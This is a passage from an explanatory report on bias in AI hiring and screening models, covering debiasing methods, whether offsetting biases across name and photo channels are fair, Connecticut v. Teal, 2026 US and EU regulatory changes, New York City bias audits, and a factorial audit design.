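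On the largest dataset, 377,110 chest X-rays with written reports, the gender ratios were already within 8 percent of equality with VICReg. FairSSL brought the ratio of selection rates from 1.08 to between 0.99 and 1.02, but accuracy fell from 0.74 to between 0.66 and 0.73. For race, the reported equal-opportunity ratio stayed at about 0.25 with every method, including all versions of FairSSL.

### Changing how predictions are combined

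FairReFuse acts later in the process. It trains a voice model and a face model separately, then trains a small "referee" model to merge their predictions.

Each model first goes through a causal adjustment. Depressed men and women may behave differently, so a model can learn signs of depression that apply to only one gender. The adjustment averages the prediction over both genders, in proportion to their numbers:

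P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σₛ P(Y | x, R(x, s)) × P(s)

Here Y is the diagnosis, x is the recording, s is a gender, and R is the features the model would extract in the context of that gender. Suppose the probability of depression given a recording is 0.7 in the context of women and 0.5 in the context of men. If two-thirds of speakers are women, the adjusted probability is (2/3 × 0.7) + (1/3 × 0.5), or about 0.63. In practice, Cheong, Kalkan and Gunes approximate this adjustment with a weighted blend of the average features of men and women in the training data.

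The referee then checks whether each model treats similar people alike. It compares the model's prediction for a person with the average for that person's neighbors, the five people with the most similar inputs. If the voice model predicts 0.9 for someone whose neighbors average 0.4, the difference of 0.5 suggests the prediction is inconsistent. If the face model predicts 0.55 and the neighbors average 0.50, its prediction is more consistent. A linear layer receives both predictions and both differences, and learns how to weigh them.

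On D-Vlog, FairReFuse raised the F1 score from 0.59 for ordinary fusion to 0.70 and brought all four gender ratios to between 1.02 and 1.06. Its gain on these measures was much smaller over a simpler rule that picks the more confident model's prediction. The rule scored 0.69 on F1, and only its gender ratio for selection rates, 1.20, was clearly worse than FairReFuse's 1.03. FairReFuse treated similar people more consistently, scoring 0.80 against the rule's 0.61 on the study's measure of individual fairness. Labelling everyone as depressed would give an F1 score of about 0.73 if the test videos have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, so these F1 scores are weak evidence that either system is useful.

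The method failed on one measure, the ratio of selection rates between groups, in the two smaller datasets (185 and 268 samples). The ratios were 22.58 and 18.60, compared with 0.75 and 0.84 for ordinary fusion, where 1 means equal rates. Cheong and colleagues attribute this to small denominators. Even so, the ratios are hard to reconcile with the nearly equal true-positive rates they report for the same models. A model that finds most of the depressed people in a group can flag almost nobody there only if very few people in the group are depressed.

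A developer can also change the cutoffs without changing the predictions. Zhao and colleagues describe a clinical method that sets a separate, partly random cutoff for each group. It doesn't require access to the model or its training data, but it does require knowing each person's group at the time of the decision. In US hiring, the federal ban on adjusting scores by group would also apply to this method.

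### What the methods require

| Method | Test data | Group labels in training | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing biographies | 24,000 synthetic profiles | Not needed | Finds more of the best applicants |
| Masking influential words | Same profiles | Needed to choose the words | Finds more of the best applicants |
| Adversarial training | Same profiles | Needed | Finds more of the best applicants |
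| MultiFair | Two sets of 10,000 patients, plus chest X-rays | Needed, with a separate model for each attribute | Higher accuracy |
| FairSSL | Four datasets, from 53 people to 377,110 X-rays | Not in the objective | 1 to 8 points less accurate on X-rays |
| FairReFuse | Three datasets of 185 to 961 samples | Needed | F1 0.01 above the simpler rule on D-Vlog |

The gains in the first three rows are relative to a model trained on biased labels from the original text. They depend on the planted penalty, and removing gender from real records could also remove relevant evidence. MultiFair has the strongest evidence from real data, but each of its models targets one attribute, so the results don't show whether a single model can be made fairer by both gender and race.

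None of these studies retrained a large general-purpose model to reduce its bias. Peña and colleagues left the weights of BERT and RoBERTa unchanged, and both models, which they call large language models, are small by current standards. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys also left two commercial text encoders from OpenAI unchanged and trained only a small network on their outputs. An employer who sends résumés to a commercial model cannot apply gradient reversal to it, but can withhold the photo, scrub the text and compare the scores before and after. However, these studies tested scrubbing only on short biographies, not on full résumés read by a commercial model.

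## Is a system fair if its biases cancel?

Suppose a model scores the same résumé four times, with different names and photos. It gives 70 points out of 100 when the name and photo are both a man's or both a woman's. With a woman's name and a man's photo it gives 66, and with a man's name and a woman's photo it gives 73. An audit that compared typical male and female applicants would find no gap, although the model responds to gender in both the name and the photo. Whether this is unfair depends on whether fairness concerns only the final result or also how the model reaches it.

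### The case for judging the result

Applicants care about getting the job, and hiring decisions depend on the combined score from all channels. If equally qualified men and women have the same chance of an interview, women as a group are not disadvantaged, even if individual channels are biased.

A rule that every part must be neutral is also hard to apply. An auditor could treat the biography as one part or each of its sentences as a separate part, and almost any sentence will slightly favor some group. Few hiring systems or human recruiters would pass such a test. Repairing one part can even make the result worse. If a developer makes the model above ignore names but leaves the photo effect, women will score 73 and men 70. Dwork and Ilvento's finding that biased parts can form a fair whole counts against such a rule.

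### The case for looking inside

The opposing view is that a trait irrelevant to the job should not affect anyone's score. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), asks of any screening device, "does it actually measure what the job requires?" A face doesn't measure ability, so the three points added for a woman's photo are unjustified, even if a deduction elsewhere offsets them.

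The biases also fail to cancel for some people. If the model treats "Ashley" as a woman's name and "Ryan" as a man's, a man called Ashley scores 66 and a woman called Ryan scores 73, even though their qualifications are identical. Nobody designed or maintains the balance, so a software update or a missing photo could upset it, as in the earlier examples.

Defenders of equal outcomes can reply that every selection method misjudges some individuals, and that an employer can retest the system regularly and correct it if a gap appears. This is a good answer to random errors, but it is weaker here because the errors predictably affect certain people, and the employer could avoid some of them by not asking for a photo.

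### Within one person or across people

Much of the disagreement is about who receives the offsetting errors. In the opening example, a woman with a typically female name and a photo loses points and gets them back, so she ends up with the score she would have had as a man. She has little reason to object, except that the errors may stop cancelling.

Now suppose the model deducts 4 points from every woman for her name, and its photo channel adds 8 points for women under 40 and nothing for older women. If half of the women are under 40, the average gap between men and women is again zero. But younger women gain 4 points and older women lose 4, and the younger women's gain does not compensate the older women.

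The case for judging only the result is therefore much stronger when biases cancel within each person than when they cancel across people.

### Connecticut v. Teal

The U.S. Supreme Court considered whether biases can cancel across people in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Four Black employees of a state agency had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years but failed the written test required to keep the position. They sued under Title VII, arguing that the test excluded Black candidates disproportionately and had not been shown to relate to the job.

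About a month before the trial, the state promoted people from the list of those who had passed. It considered past performance, supervisors' recommendations and seniority, and took steps that the appeals court called an affirmative-action program. The table shows the effect of each stage. The last column is the rate for Black candidates divided by the rate for White candidates.

| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio |
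|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, among those who passed | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, among all who took the test | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The second stage more than reversed the effect of the first. The state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defense.

The justices rejected that argument by five votes to four. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that Title VII protects each individual's opportunity to compete, and that an employer may not discriminate against some members of a group because it treats other members well. If Black candidates had passed at the White rate, about 12 more of them would have reached the second stage, and promoting 11 others did not help those 12. The state could still defend the test by proving that it measured skills a supervisor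 needs, so the ruling did not in itself make the test illegal.

Justice Powell's dissent is the best legal argument for the opposing view. Plaintiffs in a disparate-impact case, which challenges a neutral practice for its unequal effects, rely on group statistics and don't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Powell argued that if plaintiffs may use group figures from one stage, the employer must be allowed to answer with group figures from the whole process. He also predicted that employers would drop their tests or turn to quotas.

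The majority's reasoning fits the facts better, though the dissent has a point about consistency, because the second stage favored different people from those the test excluded.

### The "bottom line" in the Uniform Guidelines

The state also relied on the 1978 federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. Under section 4C, federal agencies will usually not take enforcement action over the impact of one component if the total selection process has no adverse impact.

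This provision describes only how agencies choose their cases. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the agencies had explicitly left the underlying legal question open in the guidelines, and had said that a person rejected because of one component could still go to court. An employer whose biases cancel could expect the government not to act against it, but could still lose a lawsuit brought by a rejected applicant.

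### Why a fused score fits Teal imperfectly

The test in *Teal* was a separate hurdle, and anyone who failed it was eliminated. In a fused score, a low photo score only lowers the total, and a strong biography may make up for it.

In a footnote to his dissent, Powell suggested that employers could combine test results into a single overall decision, which in his view would fall outside the ruling unless the final decisions had a disparate impact. Connecticut could then have promoted considerably fewer Black candidates without liability. The footnote doesn't bind courts, but modern scoring models work much as it describes.

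A score that is averaged with another can still act as a pass-fail test. Suppose a system averages a photo score and a biography score, each between 0 and 1, and invites everyone whose average is at least 0.6. An applicant who scores below 0.2 on the photo cannot get an invitation even with a perfect biography score, so a plaintiff could argue that *Teal* applies.

The method of fusion may matter too. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, plaintiffs normally have to identify the particular practice causing the impact, but they may challenge a whole decision process as one practice if they show that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. With late fusion, an expert could analyze the photo model separately, but with early fusion there may be no separate photo model to analyze. Treating the whole model as one practice would then help plaintiffs when the total gap is large, but when biases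 cancel, they would have no overall disparity to show.

The majority objected to offsetting one person's loss with another person's gain. That objection is much weaker when the same woman loses 4 points for her name and recovers them through her photo. It still applies fully to the man called Ashley, though he might struggle to define a protected group that the model disadvantages.

According to the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court's oral argument, a justice imagined a test on which Black candidates needed 75 to pass and White candidates needed 65, but the final result was balanced. The majority opinion later made clear that a balanced result would not excuse an openly discriminatory policy. A model that infers gender from a face and deducts points for it is similar, but the employer may not know about the deduction, and claims of deliberate discrimination depend on intent.

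### Federal enforcement in 2026

The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases. An executive order of April 2025 called for eliminating this form of liability "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC then decided to end investigations based on it, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Both sources are law firms' briefings for employers.

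The Office of Legal Counsel's June opinion described earlier, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), goes further. The office's lawyers accept unequal results only as evidence that an employer probably discriminated on purpose. They would presume that selection procedures relate to the job, and require an employer to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Plaintiffs would have to prove which specific practice caused the disparity and offer an alternative that works equally well with less disparity.

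On this reading, a rejected applicant could do very little about biases that cancel. The total gap is zero, so it is not evidence of intent, and the applicant could not isolate the photo's effect without access to a system that the employer or its vendor controls.

The opinion also makes it risky to create a balance deliberately. The Office of Legal Counsel regards even a neutral-looking measure as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance, and it cites a court decision that extended similar logic to sex. An employer that added a biography model because it favored women, to offset a photo model that favored men, could face this objection. Removing the photo because it provides no information about ability would be easier to defend, since that reason is unrelated to balance.

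Agencies are meanwhile dismantling the Uniform Guidelines. The federal personnel office, OPM, has removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs' *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* withdrew the copy in the Labor Department's rules for federal contractors, effective October 26, 2026. The EEOC listed the guidelines for rescission in its plans for the coming year, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), and the proposal mentioned earlier followed. In October the agency also voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

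None of this overrules *Teal*, and private claims remain possible. Crowell & Moring expect defendants to use the opinion's arguments in court. Private plaintiffs must now do most of the work of finding hidden bias, and they may have less evidence. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reports that the EEOC has proposed to stop collecting employers' figures on race and sex, which can help both sides in a lawsuit. Those figures could reveal an unequal result, but not biases that cancel.

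### What New York City's audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, was the first US law to require bias audits of automated hiring tools. An independent auditor must examine the tool every year, and the employer must publish a summary.

Under the city's rules, the auditor calculates how often the tool selects people from each category and divides that rate by the rate for the most selected category. If the tool produces scores instead of selections, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the overall median. The categories are sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio.

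These audits cannot detect the biases in the opening example. Typical men and women both score 70, so the ratio for sex is 1.00, and auditors don't have to change names or remove photos to test their effect. The audits also don't cover age, so they would not identify the model that favored younger women over older ones.

The city's rules can detect some kinds of cancellation that a simple comparison of men with women would miss. Their combined categories of race and sex would expose the classifier from the earlier example, which accepted only Black men and White women.

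Using the median as the cutoff can also hide differences that appear at higher cutoffs. Suppose men's and women's scores both average 60 and follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 10 for men and 8 for women. Half of each group scores above 60, so the ratio is 1.00. If the employer invites only those above 75, it invites 6.7 percent of the men and 3.0 percent of the women, a ratio of about 0.46.

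Compliance is also a problem. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), by Sharma and Molamohammadi, cites research in which only 5 percent of employers had posted an audit, and an analysis of 116 audits that found missing demographic data and opaque methods. The public can therefore see very few results. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because an employer that decides its tool falls outside the law posts nothing.

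### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act instead prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions at work from biometric data such as faces and voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the European Commission's guidelines apply it to job applicants as well as employees. A system may still analyze the mood of a written answer. It may also detect that someone is smiling, but not infer from this that the person is happy.

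The ban applies whether or not a system's results differ between groups. A system that inferred enthusiasm from applicants' faces would still be illegal if it were equally accurate for men and women, or if its errors canceled. For this one kind of inference, European law supports those who object to how a system reaches its result.

Other hiring systems count as high-risk. According to Sharma and Molamohammadi, providers must use representative data, manage risks and undergo a conformity assessment, while employers must ensure human oversight, monitor results and tell applicants about the system. The Act requires providers to look for bias but doesn't specify a measure. A provider could therefore test each channel separately, or test only the final score and miss biases that cancel.

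Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as hiring, to December 2, 2027 at the latest. Employers should therefore check the date in the current consolidated text of the Act.

### An audit that varies the name and the photo

To find biases that cancel, an auditor has to change each channel while holding the other constant. The opening example contains the four scores needed for this.

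| | Man's photo | Woman's photo |
|---|---|---|
| Man's name | 70 | 73 |
| Woman's name | 66 | 70 |

The total gap is the difference between the two matched versions, 70 − 70 = 0. Changing only the name gives 66 − 70 = −4, and changing only the photo gives 73 − 70 = +3. If the two effects simply added up, a woman's name and photo together would give 69. The actual score is 70, so there is an interaction of +1:

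70 − 66 − 73 + 70 = +1

The three parts account for the total: −4 + 3 + 1 = 0.

The interaction has two possible explanations. The model may treat the combination of a woman's name and a woman's photo more favorably than either effect predicts. Or it may deduct half a point whenever the name and photo don't match, in which case the true effects are −3.5 and +3.5. The four scores are consistent with both. Adding versions with a gender-neutral name or without a photo would help tell them apart and also show what happens to applicants who leave the photo out.

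In practice the auditor would repeat the test on many résumés, with several names and faces for each gender. Editing one portrait, as in the face-swap studies, keeps clothing and background the same. If the biography suggests a gender, for example by mentioning a women's hockey team, the auditor should remove the reference or treat the biography as a third factor, which raises the number of versions from four to eight. As in the name tests described earlier, submitting the same application twice shows how much scores vary by chance.

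The number of résumés needed depends on that variation. Suppose each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 5 points. For an 80 percent chance of detecting each effect at the 5 percent significance level, the auditor needs about 25 résumés for the name effect and 44 for the photo effect. The interaction requires about 785 because it is smaller and combines the noise in four scores. Showing that the total gap is less than 1 point in either direction requires about 430. In this example, the auditor therefore needs many more résumés to show that the two biases cancel than to detect either one.

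This design also avoids the estimation problem in the résumé study by Yu and colleagues, whose six apparent cases of masking were probably statistical errors. The auditor sets the name and photo directly, so there is no need to estimate how rare combinations would score. An employer that can submit applications and see the scores can run the test without access to the model's weights, but a rejected applicant usually can't run it.

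### Different cues can give different answers

A name is only one way to indicate gender or race, and another might give a different result. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14.8 million prompts. Three language models gave advice on healthcare, salaries and legal problems. The prompts indicated the user's race or gender through a first name, an earlier conversation or an explicit label. Dialect was also used to indicate race.

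Each combination of model and task is one case, which gives nine cases for each attribute. For both race and gender, at least two cues pointed clearly in opposite directions in eight of the nine cases. For example, one cue might suggest that the model favored Black users and another that it favored White users. An audit that used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues 32.4 percent of the time for race and 22.6 percent for gender.

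These figures measure disagreement more than error, since the majority may be wrong. Names were also among the more dependable cues, as their results rarely differed from the majority for race and never did for gender. But a name may be too weak a signal to reveal a bias. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3 percent of the time from explicit labels, but only 8.6 to 35.6 percent of the time from names, depending on the source of the names.

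Adding more names may not solve this problem. Tonneau and colleagues found that names from three different sources changed the models' answers in almost identical ways, but dialect affected them quite differently. An auditor who finds a name effect of −4 should try other kinds of cue, such as a membership or a style of writing, and report each result separately, because averaging a cue that favors women with one that favors men would hide a bias.

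The experiment covered neither hiring nor photos, so the rates may not apply to them. Some cues also change more than identity. Dialect, for example, changes the wording and reading level of a request, and the models responded to reading level in all nine cases. Photos have the same problem, as in the face-editing studies.

### When the biases come from different vendors

An employer may buy a text model from one company and a photo model from another, then decide how to weight their scores and where to set the cutoff. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that each component of such a system can look fair separately while the combination discriminates, and that nobody may be able to identify the cause. The employer is legally responsible but can't inspect the models. Each vendor can inspect its own model but often doesn't see how employers use it, and may refuse to disclose details on the grounds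 that they are trade secrets.

The argument rests on a review of research and regulations, and its example of a résumé parser, a ranking model and a cutoff is hypothetical. The example is still plausible because gaps can combine to produce this result. If the two products' biases cancel instead, the employer has no reason to complain to either vendor.

Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend testing components separately and together, repeating the tests after every vendor update, and recording which version of each component scored each applicant. They also want contracts to specify who must correct a bias and how the companies will coordinate. Coordination matters especially when biases cancel. If the text vendor in the opening example removes its name effect in March and the photo vendor waits until June, women will have a three-point advantage for three months, even though the only change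 was the removal of a bias.
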